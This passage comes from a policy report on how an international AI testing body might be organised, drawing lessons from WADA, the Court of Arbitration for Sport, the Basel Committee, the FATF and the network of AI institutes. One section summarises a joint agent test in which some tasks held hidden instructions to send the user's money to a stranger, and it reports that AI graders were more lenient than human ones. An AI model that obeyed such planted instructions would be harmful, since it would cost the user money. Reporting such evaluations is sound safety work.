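| Athletes | Neutral status, if they could show they had no part in the scheme | Neutral status, unless already suspended |
| Name and flag | No flag or anthem | No flag or anthem, but "Russia" allowed on uniforms beside the words "neutral athlete" |
| Officials | Barred from major events | Barred, unless the host's head of state invited them |
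| Hosting | No Olympics or world championships | The same, for two years |

The panel also ordered RUSADA to pay WADA $1.27 million towards the cost of its investigation. At the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, 335 Russians competed as "ROC", the initials of their national Olympic committee, and won 71 medals.

This was a mild penalty for a government that had corrupted an Olympic Games and then tampered with the evidence, and it had gaps. The ban covered only world championships and the Olympics, so St Petersburg could still host seven matches of the European football championship in 2021. Russia also kept the 2022 men's world volleyball championship until it invaded Ukraine, when the federation moved the event to Poland and Slovenia.

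WADA got further with Russia than the nuclear inspectors did with North Korea. It obtained the laboratory's data, proved that someone had altered them and secured sanctions that no government could veto. Sports federations were willing to act because they lost little by holding championships without the Russian flag. Cloud companies would lose much more by dropping one of their largest customers at an AI body's request.

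### The 23 Chinese swimmers

In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, at a meet in the city of Shijiazhuang. The Chinese anti-doping agency, CHINADA, did not suspend them or announce the results. In June it reported to WADA that investigators from China's public security ministry had found traces of the drug in the kitchen of the swimmers' hotel. CHINADA concluded that the swimmers had eaten contaminated food. WADA could have appealed to CAS, but it accepted the explanation, and some of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The case did not become public until *The New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD reported it in April 2024.

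WADA gave several reasons for not appealing. The amounts of the drug were tiny, and the swimmers came from different parts of China but had stayed in the same hotel. Some had tested both positive and negative within a short time, which fits contaminated food better than deliberate doping. The pandemic kept WADA's investigators out of China, and its outside lawyers advised that an appeal would probably fail.

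The loudest critic, US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) head Travis Tygart, argued that the rules required CHINADA to suspend the swimmers provisionally and publish the finding, even if they were later cleared because of contamination. Nobody has explained how a prescription heart drug got into a hotel kitchen. WADA had also been much tougher on the Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva, who was 15 when she tested positive for the same drug and blamed contamination too. WADA took her case to CAS and won a four-year ban.

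WADA asked Eric Cottier, a retired chief prosecutor of the Swiss canton that includes Lausanne, to review its conduct. In July 2024 he found that WADA had not favoured China and that its decision not to appeal was reasonable. His findings deserve some weight because he had access to WADA's files. But WADA chose the reviewer and the questions, so critics had no reason to drop their complaint.

Contamination is a plausible explanation, and an appeal might well have failed. WADA's larger problem was that it depended on the Chinese authorities for almost all the evidence and then kept quiet about the result for almost three years. An AI body that relied on national institutes to test their own countries' models would have the same problem, and might be unable to convince anyone else even if it reached the right answer.

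According to DW, the Chinese case did lasting harm to WADA, which was still an undisputed authority when the Russian scandal broke. In June 2026 a WADA working group recommended that the host country's agency have no say in planning tests or selecting athletes at major events, according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026). An independent body would do that work, though the host's agency could still help with logistics. WADA's board approved restrictions of this kind for the Olympics and Paralympics in November. These restrictions would not have changed the Chinese case, which began at a domestic competition.

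### American dues

The American government had been threatening to withhold money from WADA since the Russian scandal. The United States pays twice as much as Canada, the second-largest contributor among more than 180 countries, according to KSL's *Squabble grows as US government holds back 2024 funding*. An American government report on the agency, available from USADA (2020), put the US share at 14.5 percent of all government contributions. Congress then let the White House drug policy office decide whether to pay.

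The Biden administration withheld the US dues to WADA for 2024, and the Trump administration has not paid for 2025 or 2026. RNZ's *Doping* (2025) reports that the drug policy office told Reuters it wanted "commonsense reforms to restore trust" in the system. The unpaid dues are $3,624,983 for 2024, $3,842,482 for 2025 and $3,957,756 for 2026, a total of $11,425,221, according to Mile. A Minute.'s *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026).

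On February 3, 2026, President Trump signed a law that blocks further US payments to WADA until it undergoes an outside audit (Steptoe, *US tensions with WADA continue against an Olympic backdrop*, 2026). WADA's president, Witold Bańka, rejected the demand two days later at the Winter Olympics in Italy, listing the audits that WADA already undergoes (AP, *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*, 2026). WADA pointed out that independent auditors examine its financial statements every year (eNCA, *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*).

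The American request is not redundant, because an audit of WADA's accounts would not establish whether it handled the Chinese case properly. But if the United States can make its dues conditional on an audit it designs, 180 other governments can do the same. WADA would do better to commission a broad review from people its critics helped to choose.

WADA has few ways to make a government pay. Its statutes bar officials of a government in arrears from sitting on the board, and the United States lost its seat in 2025. The statutes do not let WADA punish the country's athletes, as USADA emphasised when it supported the decision to withhold the money. In March 2026 WADA's leaders considered a rule that would keep officials of non-paying governments out of international sporting events. Pells (2026) reported in *The World Anti-Doping Agency wants to ban Trump and U.S. government officials* that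 the rule could in principle apply even to the US president. WADA's leaders put off the decision until meetings in September and November, according to *World Anti-Doping Agency Tables Funds Withholding Discussion* (2026). It seems unlikely that anyone would enforce such a rule at the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, where American officers will provide security.

The matching formula makes a missing payment more expensive. If the Olympic movement withheld its share too, the unpaid American dues for 2026 would cost WADA about $7.9 million, or roughly 15 percent of that year's budget of about $52 million:

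2 × $3.96 million = $7.92 million

WADA can survive this for a while. By September it had collected 88 percent of what governments owed for 2026, and its 2027 budget is 8.5 percent larger, at $56.3 million. But it ran a $3.1 million deficit in 2024 and has since cut research grants and travel and left posts empty, A Mile. A Minute. reported.

Russia has not paid either, though it says it sent its 2023 contribution, about $1.27 million, in December 2024. It thinks a bank in Luxembourg may have frozen the money because of sanctions. A body can therefore lose income from a member that is willing to pay if banks will not transfer the money.

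### The Rodchenkov Act

The United States also has a law that lets its own prosecutors do part of WADA's job. The Rodchenkov Anti-Doping Act, which Trump signed in December 2020, makes it a crime to take part in a scheme to influence a major international competition through doping. It covers competitions with at least one American athlete, at least three foreign athletes, and an American sponsor or broadcaster, even if the scheme takes place entirely abroad. Coaches, doctors and officials can get up to ten years in prison, but athletes who only take the drugs do not face charges under the act.

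WADA welcomed more help with investigations but objected to one country claiming criminal jurisdiction over sport in other countries. It feared that other governments would pass similar laws, and that whistleblowers would stay silent if talking to WADA could expose them to prosecution in the United States. It also complained that Congress had left American professional leagues and college sport out of the law.

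Prosecutors have used the act cautiously. Their first case was against Eric Lira, a therapist in Texas who had supplied drugs to the Nigerian sprinter Blessing Okagbare before the Tokyo Olympics. Lira pleaded guilty, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to three months in prison. The Chinese case is a harder test of the act's reach, since any country might have prosecuted a man who sold banned drugs on its own soil. In 2024 American investigators served a subpoena on the executive director of World Aquatics, the swimming federation based in Lausanne.

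The IOC responded when it awarded the 2034 Winter Olympics to Salt Lake City in July 2024, adding a contract clause that let it take the Games away if the United States did not respect WADA's authority. Utah's leaders accepted the clause and promised to press the federal government. But they do not control federal prosecutors or Congress, and a year and a half later Congress passed a law stopping US payments to WADA.

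An American president who thought an AI body was too lenient could push Congress for a similar law. The law might make it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to falsify safety tests of a model on sale to Americans. That would help an honest inspectorate catch cheats, but its staff abroad would have to worry about American subpoenas.

### A court with its seat in Lausanne

The International Olympic Committee founded the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in 1984 to keep sports disputes out of dozens of national courts. It hears doping appeals from all over the world. Under rule 28 of CAS's *Code of Sports-related Arbitration*, the seat of every panel is Lausanne, so in law the arbitration takes place in Switzerland even if the panel questions witnesses in New York or Shanghai. The parties cannot choose another seat, and only Switzerland's highest court, the Federal Supreme Court, can set an award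 aside, as Aceris Law explains.

Seating the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne favours no country's athletes, but it puts the court close to the sports bodies. Daily Jus' *Red Card for the Court of Arbitration for Sport* (2025) attributes the choice to the fact that the IOC is based there and many federations are based elsewhere in Switzerland. At first the IOC also paid for CAS and could change its statutes. In 1993 a German horse rider, Elmar Gundel, challenged a doping penalty, and the Swiss judges upheld the award but criticised CAS's ties to the IOC. CAS then reformed itself to become independent, and the judges later accepted that it was, according to *The application of Swiss law in doping cases before the CAS*.

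A council of 22 lawyers now finances CAS and chooses its arbitrators. Under the CAS statutes, federations and Olympic committees appoint 14 of the council's members, and athletes elect none. Those 14 choose four more with athletes' interests in mind, and the 18 then choose the last four from people independent of the sports bodies.

The Swiss judges review CAS awards on only a few grounds. They check whether the panel was properly formed and had jurisdiction, whether it decided the claims before it, whether it treated the parties fairly, and whether the result violates public policy. An award can stand even if the panel got the facts or the law badly wrong. Parties challenge about 6 percent of awards each year, according to ICAS (2025), the CAS council, and they rarely win.

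The Chinese swimmer Sun Yang challenged his ban in the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. WADA had won an eight-year ban against him at CAS in February 2020. In December the court annulled the award because the panel's president had posted angry messages about Chinese people who mistreat dogs, which cast doubt on the panel's impartiality. The court could not have shortened the ban because it thought eight years was too long. A new CAS panel reheard the case and banned him for four years and three months.

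### Semenya v. Switzerland

Caster Semenya, a South African runner, won Olympic gold at 800 metres in 2012 and 2016. In 2018 the world athletics federation, based in Monaco, announced that women with certain differences in sex development would have to lower their natural testosterone to run in some events. Semenya refused. CAS found in 2019 that the rules were discriminatory but necessary, reasonable and proportionate. The Swiss court dismissed her appeal in 2020 because the award did not violate public policy.

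Semenya could not take the federation to the European Court of Human Rights, because only states are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. She instead sued Switzerland because its court had upheld the award (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025). Semenya is South African, and the federation is based in Monaco. Switzerland's only connection with the dispute was that the arbitration had its seat there.

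In July 2023 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found, by four votes to three, that Switzerland had failed to protect Caster Semenya from discrimination. The Swiss government asked for a rehearing, and on July 10, 2025 the 17-judge Grand Chamber held by 15 votes to 2 that Switzerland had denied her a fair hearing, according to Sports and Crime's *The Finish Line of Caster Semenya’s Judicial Marathon*. The Grand Chamber found that the Swiss court should have examined the CAS award with particular rigour, because athletes have to accept CAS arbitration and Semenya's fundamental civil rights were at stake, according to White & Case's *European Court of Human Rights delivers final ruling*.

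The European Court of Human Rights overturned its chamber's ruling on discrimination and, by 13 votes to 4, declared Semenya's complaints about private life, discrimination and the lack of a remedy inadmissible. According to OII Europe's *Semenya v. Switzerland* (2025), she did not come under Switzerland's jurisdiction for those complaints because nothing tied her to Swiss territory. But her appeal to a Swiss court was enough to make Switzerland responsible for giving her a fair hearing there.

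The Grand Chamber did not decide whether the testosterone rules were lawful, and its judgment neither cancelled the CAS award nor let Semenya race. She would have had to ask the Swiss court to reopen the case. By then the federation had tightened its rules. The judgment also leaves it uncertain how closely Swiss judges must review CAS awards in other disputes, because a runner's bodily integrity is a stronger reason for close scrutiny than a club's transfer fee.

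### RFC Seraing v. FIFA

Three weeks later the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a financial dispute between RFC Seraing, a small Belgian football club, and FIFA, the world football federation in Zurich. The club had sold an investment company part of the economic rights to some of its players, which FIFA prohibits. FIFA fined the club 150,000 Swiss francs and barred it from registering new players for a time. CAS largely upheld the penalties in 2017, and the Swiss court dismissed the club's appeal in 2018.

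The club had also gone to court in Belgium, arguing that FIFA's ban broke EU rules on competition and free movement. Belgian judges had to decide whether the CAS award, which the Swiss court had left standing, prevented them from reconsidering the question. They referred this to the Court of Justice, which ruled on August 1, 2025. According to Mondaq's *Sporting disputes coming to Dublin*, the Court of Justice held that an award about sport as an economic activity in the EU cannot finally settle the matter between the parties unless a court that can refer questions to it has first reviewed the award. Swiss courts cannot make such referrals because Switzerland is outside the EU.

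EU judges must therefore be able to check whether a CAS award respects the basic rules of EU law, including competition law, and to suspend its effects in the meantime. They cannot retry every doping case or annul awards from arbitrations seated in Lausanne. Agrawal (2025) points out that the Court did not object to sports arbitration in principle. The Court also did not decide whether FIFA's ban on investors was lawful, so the Belgian courts have to consider that question, a decade after FIFA punished the club.

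European football's governing body, UEFA, had begun to prepare for this problem in 2024, when it amended its rules on authorising new competitions so that CAS could hear disputes about them with Dublin as the legal seat. An Irish court would then review the award and could refer questions to the Court of Justice. The change had had "limited effect" by May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *UEFA change ‘could boost Dublin arbitration’* (2026). Since July 1, 2026, UEFA's statutes have also allowed a Dublin seat for other kinds of dispute, as McCann FitzGerald's *Dublin expected as the venue for CAS Sports Arbitrations after UEFA Reform* (2026) explains.

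### Arbitration for an AI body

Arbitration might have spared AFRINIC years in the Mauritian courts, but the two rulings of 2025 limit how much it would protect a private testing body. Suppose a foundation in Geneva fails a model, an arbitration panel upholds the result, and the developer appeals to the Swiss court. If the judges review the award only superficially, the developer can claim that Switzerland denied it a fair hearing, a right companies also have. That claim would be stronger if the developer needed a certificate to sell the model, because it would have had no real choice about accepting arbitration. However, the developer couldn't rely on the protections for a person's body and private life that helped Semenya's case.

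The Swiss government would have to defend itself over a test it had not ordered, in a dispute between parties such as an American developer and an international foundation. A cautious host might then ask for a say in how the foundation chooses its arbitrators and runs its hearings. That would improve the procedure, but it would also give the host some influence over a body that had come to Switzerland to avoid such influence.

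Moving the seat to Singapore would end review by the European Court of Human Rights but not by the EU's courts, because the Seraing ruling depends on where the economic activity takes place. Its reasoning could well extend from football to AI, in which case a developer selling its model in Germany could ask a German judge whether the award was compatible with EU competition law.

Vienna or Dublin would have an advantage over Geneva here. Austrian and Irish courts are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights and can also refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, so one careful review could satisfy both European courts. American and Chinese developers would then have to accept that judges in the EU, which already regulates them, would make the final decision in their disputes with the testing body.

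## The Basel Committee, the FATF and the AI institutes: committees that are not legal entities

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is not a legal entity, so a bank that objects to its capital rules cannot sue it in Switzerland or anywhere else. Central banks and bank regulators agree on standards at the Committee's meetings, then make their own binding versions at home. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, works in much the same way from Paris. Since 2024 a network of government AI institutes has tried something similar without an office.

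### How the Basel Committee works

The governors of the G10 central banks created the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of Herstatt, a German bank, left banks abroad unpaid. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States and China, according to its *Institutions represented on the BCBS*.

Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, members decide by consensus, and their decisions "do not have legal force". Members promise to put each standard into their national rules by an agreed date and to let other members review the result. Each standard is a minimum, so any country can adopt stricter rules.

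The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which holds reserves for central banks, provides the Basel Committee's secretariat, and most of the secretariat's professional staff are on loan from the Committee's members. Seven governments founded the BIS by treaty in 1930, although it is legally a company whose shareholders are central banks. The treaty forbids those governments to seize the bank's property, even in war. A 1987 agreement with Switzerland protects the bank's premises and archives and makes it immune from most lawsuits. The Committee's staff and papers therefore have much of the protection of a treaty organisation, though no government has ratified a treaty about the Committee.

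In return, the Committee has to accept the BIS's decisions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the BIS suspended the Russian central bank's access to BIS meetings and services. The Committee still lists the Russian bank as a member, with a footnote about the suspension. An organisation that hosts an AI committee's secretariat could likewise decide who may attend the committee's meetings.

### What a Basel standard requires

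Banks must fund part of their lending with their own capital, which absorbs losses. Risky loans count for more than safe ones, and a bank needs capital worth at least 8 percent of the risk-weighted total, plus various buffers. Large banks may estimate the risks with their own models, which gives them an incentive to produce low estimates, since these reduce the capital they need.

Basel III is the set of standards that the Committee wrote after the financial crisis of 2008. Its last part, agreed in December 2017, limits what banks can gain from their own models through an "output floor":

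risk-weighted assets = the larger of (own-model figure) and (72.5% × standard figure)

Suppose a bank's models put its risk-weighted assets at 50 billion euros, while the standard formula gives 100 billion. The floor requires the bank to use 72.5 billion as its total, which raises the capital it needs from 4 billion euros to 5.8 billion, an increase of 45 percent.

AI developers that test their own models have a similar conflict of interest. A regulator could likewise refuse to accept a developer's estimate of a model's risks if it fell too far below an outside tester's.

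### Basel III in 2026

The Committee wanted the 2017 rules in force from January 2023, a year later than first planned because of the pandemic. The largest financial centres have taken different approaches, especially to the rules for assets that banks trade on markets (the "trading book").

| | Most of the rules | Trading-book rules | Output floor at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's timetable | January 2023 | January 2023 | 2028 |
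| European Union | January 2025 | January 2027, after two postponements | 2032 |
| Britain | January 2027 | January 2027, or 2028 for banks' own models | 2030 |
| United States | New proposals in March 2026 | New proposals in March 2026 | No date set in March 2026 |

The EU has applied most of the package since January 1, 2025, according to the legal news service JD Supra. It has delayed the trading-book rules, and in November 2025 the European Commission began consulting on relief from them that could last until 2029. Mondaq reports that the relief would cover areas where other jurisdictions had deviated from the standard or planned to. In January 2025 Britain delayed its own rules by a year, partly because it did not know what the United States would do. The accounting firm KPMG gives the resulting timetable.

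American regulators first proposed their version of the Basel III rules in July 2023. It would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent, and the banks' lobbyists ran television advertisements against it and prepared to sue. The regulators proposed a new version on March 19, 2026, described in Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two*. It should lower capital requirements across the industry, according to Deloitte's *US Basel III endgame 2026*.

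Each delay gave the next government a reason to wait. Global Finance's *Basel III Framework Faces Reworking* reported that the Commission had cited the international "level playing field". This is a fair concern, because a bank in Frankfurt competes with one in New York. But the Committee cannot order late members to adopt the rules. It can only publish reviews, and governments can tolerate bad ones. In December 2014 its reviewers gave the EU the second-lowest of four grades, "materially non-compliant", partly because EU law exempted many derivatives trades from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption and faced no penalty.

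The Committee has still achieved a good deal. Its members put the earlier parts of Basel III into law, and the main capital ratio of large international banks rose from about 7 percent in 2011 to more than 13 percent. Many countries outside the Committee have also adopted its rules. Regulators can press one another by refusing to let banks from badly supervised countries open branches.

An AI committee could copy the Basel Committee's approach if its members had the same powers at home, but it would struggle to keep up with AI development. The Basel capital floor agreed in 2017 will take 15 years to apply in full across the EU, and a developer may replace its best model several times in one year. The members might do better to agree on short technical standards that national regulators had already promised to adopt, as governments do with the list of drugs banned in sport.

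### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 governments founded the FATF in Paris in 1989. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a treaty organisation of mostly rich countries, employs the FATF's staff, who work at OECD headquarters. The OECD's immunities in France cover them, although the FATF is not part of the OECD. The FATF's founding mandate creates no legal duties. It has 40 members, including Russia, which it has suspended. Its wider network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026).

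The FATF has 40 recommendations for governments, such as requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Officials from other countries check whether a government has followed them.

1. The assessors read the country's laws and grade them against each recommendation.
2. They visit for two or three weeks and judge whether the laws work in practice, using evidence such as prosecutions and seized assets.
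3. The members discuss the report at a plenary meeting, adopt it and publish it.
4. A country with serious failings usually gets a year to correct them. If it does not, the plenary can put it on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", which everyone calls the grey list.
5. The country commits to an action plan with deadlines. When it has finished, assessors visit again and the plenary decides whether to remove it.

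The second step is worth copying because a government can pass an AI safety law and never hire anyone to enforce it, and an assessor who read only the statute would miss this.

The FATF adds countries to its grey list or removes them at most meetings. In October 2025 it removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa (FATF, 2025). South Africa had spent 32 months on the list and had 22 actions to complete. The FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026 (FATF, 2026) and removed Algeria and Namibia in June.

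A separate black list names countries with worse failings. In October 2025 these were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to Legality Simplified's *FATF Updates List of High-Risk and Monitored Jurisdictions*. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against North Korea and Iran, such as limiting financial dealings with them.

### Why banks react to the lists

National authorities and banks turn the FATF's grey list into a penalty. The FATF itself does not tell banks to avoid listed countries, or even to make extra checks on every customer there. The EU keeps its own list of high-risk countries, based largely on the FATF's, and banks must check transactions involving those countries more closely. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) tells firms to stay up to date with the grey list.

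Suppose a small bank in Port Moresby keeps an account at a bank in Frankfurt so that local importers can pay European suppliers. Once Papua New Guinea is on the EU's list, the German bank must ask more about where the money comes from and get a senior manager to approve the relationship. The account may earn the German bank only a few thousand euros a year, which can be less than the extra checks cost, so the bank may close it. No official has ordered the closure, and the importers cannot sue the FATF because it is not a legal entity.

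Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated the cost in an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They compared capital flows into 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017, in years when each country was or was not on the list. A machine-learning method helped them choose which other influences to control for from a long list of candidates. They found that inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country was on the list. For an economy of $50 billion, that would be:

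0.076 × $50 billion = $3.8 billion

The estimate is large, but it is probably better evidence that listing hurts an economy than of how much it hurts. The FATF lists countries whose institutions are weak, and investors may leave for the same reason. The method can correct for this only where the data measure the weakness. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect in SWIFT payment records in 2016. Listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. The two studies measure different things, but both suggest that a committee without legal powers can do real damage to an economy.

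National authorities can also depart from the committee's decisions. The FATF removed the United Arab Emirates from its grey list in February 2024, but two months later the European Parliament blocked the EU from doing the same. The country stayed on the EU's list until 2025.

### Russia's suspension, and rules made by a few

On February 24, 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia, the first member it had ever suspended. Russia can no longer attend FATF meetings, but it must still follow the standards and pay its dues. It also remains a member of the FATF's regional body for Eurasia. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to put Russia on its black list, but Russia was not on it in October 2025.

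The FATF's members could suspend Russia without amending a treaty, and France, where the staff work, needed no special power to bring the suspension about. This makes a committee more flexible than the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relies on inspection by treaty, but that flexibility should worry any government that expects to be in the minority. A treaty usually sets out when members can suspend a state and gives that state some chance to object. The FATF's members decided that Russia's conduct violated the group's core principles, and Russia had no court in which to contest the decision.

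Governments outside the FATF complain that they have to obey rules they did not write. About 160 jurisdictions belong only to the regional bodies, which send delegations to the plenary but do not give each country its own seat. Yet banks will punish these countries if they fail to comply. The FATF has started inviting a few of them as guests, who can listen and speak but not block a decision.

The complaint is stronger because listing seems to be harder on weak countries than on powerful ones with the same gaps. In 2016 the FATF's assessors gave the United States the lowest grade on the recommendation about identifying the real owners of companies, but the country never went on the grey list. Congress passed a law on company ownership in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the law's reporting rules.

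Richer countries have also been listed, however. Monaco, Croatia and the United Arab Emirates have been on the grey list, as has Türkiye, a FATF member. The FATF has also changed its criteria for the current round of evaluations so that the least developed countries face listing only if they pose a significant risk. The change is sensible, although the existing members made it.

### The network of AI institutes

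Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 to test advanced models. Other governments followed, and the institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

In San Diego in December 2025, the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has no legal personality, headquarters or treaty. Civil servants in ten administrations do its work, each under the law of their own jurisdiction.

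China is not in the network of AI institutes, although it belongs to both the Basel Committee and the FATF. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. NIST describes its international work partly as a way to "counter authoritarian influence", which seems unlikely to encourage China to join.

The institutes have run three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first in 2024, trying out shared methods on one of Meta's models. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reported that the network published the first results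 of the third test at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025.

The third test dealt with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how Singapore ran one part of it. Two models attempted 158 tasks, half involving fraud and half involving leaks of private information, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Humans then judged whether the agent had behaved safely.

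The larger model passed about 46 percent of the time on average and the smaller one about 23 percent. Neither did well in any language, and their best scores were about 57 and 35 percent. These figures overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not complete one. The team ran each combination of model and language only once, and translation errors broke some of the tools.

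The most useful finding for an oversight body is that AI judges tended to be more lenient than human ones. Two other AI models graded the same behaviour that the humans had graded, and disagreed with them in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI judges classed the request as harmless. A laboratory that relied on AI judges alone would pass some models that a human would fail.

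Britain led the other part, on hacking. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office gave two open models 119 practice challenges and changed one setting at a time, such as the limit on how much text an agent could produce. They wanted to know how much such choices alter the result, because two governments using different settings could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

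Seah and colleagues do not name the models, and they state that the aim was to improve methods rather than to judge products. Leaving the models unnamed makes cooperation easier, but it also means that a hospital in Nairobi cannot use the results to decide which agent to buy. The United States is not among the nine participants, although the hacking part used test code that its centre had written.

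The network's members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide explains how outside testers should choose existing tests, run them and draw out a model's full abilities. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. These gaps are understandable in a first document, but they include most of what a government would want to know before letting a company release a frontier model. The members plan to cover agents next.

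### Seventeen days without access

The Basel Committee's members can fine a bank or take away its licence, but most of the AI institutes, other than the EU's AI Office, have no such power over developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's institute cannot compel a company to show it anything. The institute relies on companies' goodwill, and in September 2026 another member of the network interfered with it.

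The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had finished testing them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the reason was that "they're American companies". The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that the companies did not object, and that President Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

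Washington reversed the decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on a report in the Telegraph. Access resumed after only 17 days, but both companies had released new models just before the interruption became public, and access restored after a model's release comes too late for pre-release testing.

The American government could go straight to the companies, which are on its own territory, without suing the British institute, freezing its accounts or refusing anyone a visa. The network offered Britain no protection, because its members have never promised not to interfere with one another's access. They could add that promise without a treaty, though an administration that thinks American agencies should go first would be unlikely to sign.

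Britain has also been making agreements with individual countries. Two days after the reported reversal, it announced a renewed partnership with Canada that covers information on frontier risks and possible joint evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Such an agreement suits two governments that already trust each other, but neither can order an American company to hand over a model.

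Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. It would need the superpowers' consent to do so, as events in September showed. They also want the institute to help build a market of private testing firms, whose work would be less exposed to pressure from Washington. This is more practical, because several national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, and can keep their copies.

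A small permanent staff would keep a record of the network's agreements when the coordinator changed. The OECD could provide one, as it does for the FATF, and it already hosts the Global Partnership on AI. The staff would have immunity in France from the start. But they could not hold model weights unless the OECD accepted responsibility for protecting them, which it has little reason to do.

### Certifying states instead of companies

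*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining the FATF's method with trade law. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states, rather than companies, for meeting them. Each state would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the state was doing this properly. The scheme would exclude military AI.

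Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues suggest making both measures a condition of certification, so that a government could not join and still trade freely with those outside.

They borrow from aviation and shipping as well as from the FATF. The UN's aviation agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and governments act on this kind of judgement. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's regulator after its own assessment. Until September 2023, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add routes, however safe each airline was. The paper *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) makes the same comparison, noting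 that these bodies monitor jurisdictions and sometimes check that governments enforce their own rules.

The design would make it much easier to choose a seat. An organisation that assessed regulators would need offices, visas for its assessors and somewhere safe to keep reports, but not a laboratory holding unreleased models. The host could still try to influence the assessment of its own regulator. The FATF addresses this risk by sending assessors from other countries and having the whole membership adopt the report.

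Certification needs more trust than it first seems to. The assessors would have to determine whether a national regulator had tested a dangerous model competently, and the evidence would include many of the company's secrets. If they accepted the regulator's summary instead, they would depend on national authorities for the facts, as the World Anti-Doping Agency did over the Chinese swimmers. Assessors in banking can count prosecutions, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent measure for AI.

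### A chip importer in Malaysia

Suppose the organisation exists, the United States has joined, and Malaysia has not been certified because it does not yet license large training runs. A company in Johor orders 20,000 AI chips at $30,000 each, for $600 million. An American firm designed them, a Taiwanese factory made them with Dutch machines, and their memory came from South Korea.

The American designer applies for an export licence, and the US government refuses because Malaysia is uncertified. Trying another supplier wouldn't help the company in Johor, because Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are also certified and must apply the same rule. The company's data centre stands empty. The company isn't being punished for its own conduct, but it can't get the chips released alone, so it lobbies its government. Malaysia passes a licensing law and hires inspectors. Assessors visit, the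 organisation certifies the country, and the chips arrive.

This could well work, because the company wants the chips badly, few places make them, and a licensing office costs far less than $600 million. Smuggling would weaken the rule. The company could buy through a middleman in a certified state, so the members would need to track where chips went after the first sale.

The case also shows why it helps to certify "jurisdictions" rather than states. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China would oppose its membership of a treaty organisation. The FATF's regional body for Asia gets round this by admitting Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei. An AI organisation that could not do the same would leave out the place that makes most advanced chips.

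The ban on goods would be much harder to enforce. A Malaysian factory might use a locally trained model to inspect circuit boards that end up in a German washing machine. Customs officers could not see this, so governments would have to rely on declarations from suppliers, or limit the ban to products in which AI plays an obvious part, such as software and robots.

Trade law would probably allow a careful version. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against the ban in 1998, because American officials had applied it in a discriminatory way and demanded essentially the same programme as their own. The United States then agreed to accept other methods that were equally effective. Malaysia challenged the revised scheme and lost in 2001. An AI organisation could likewise let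 each country choose its own rules, provided they were as effective as the standard.

### If the United States or China stays out

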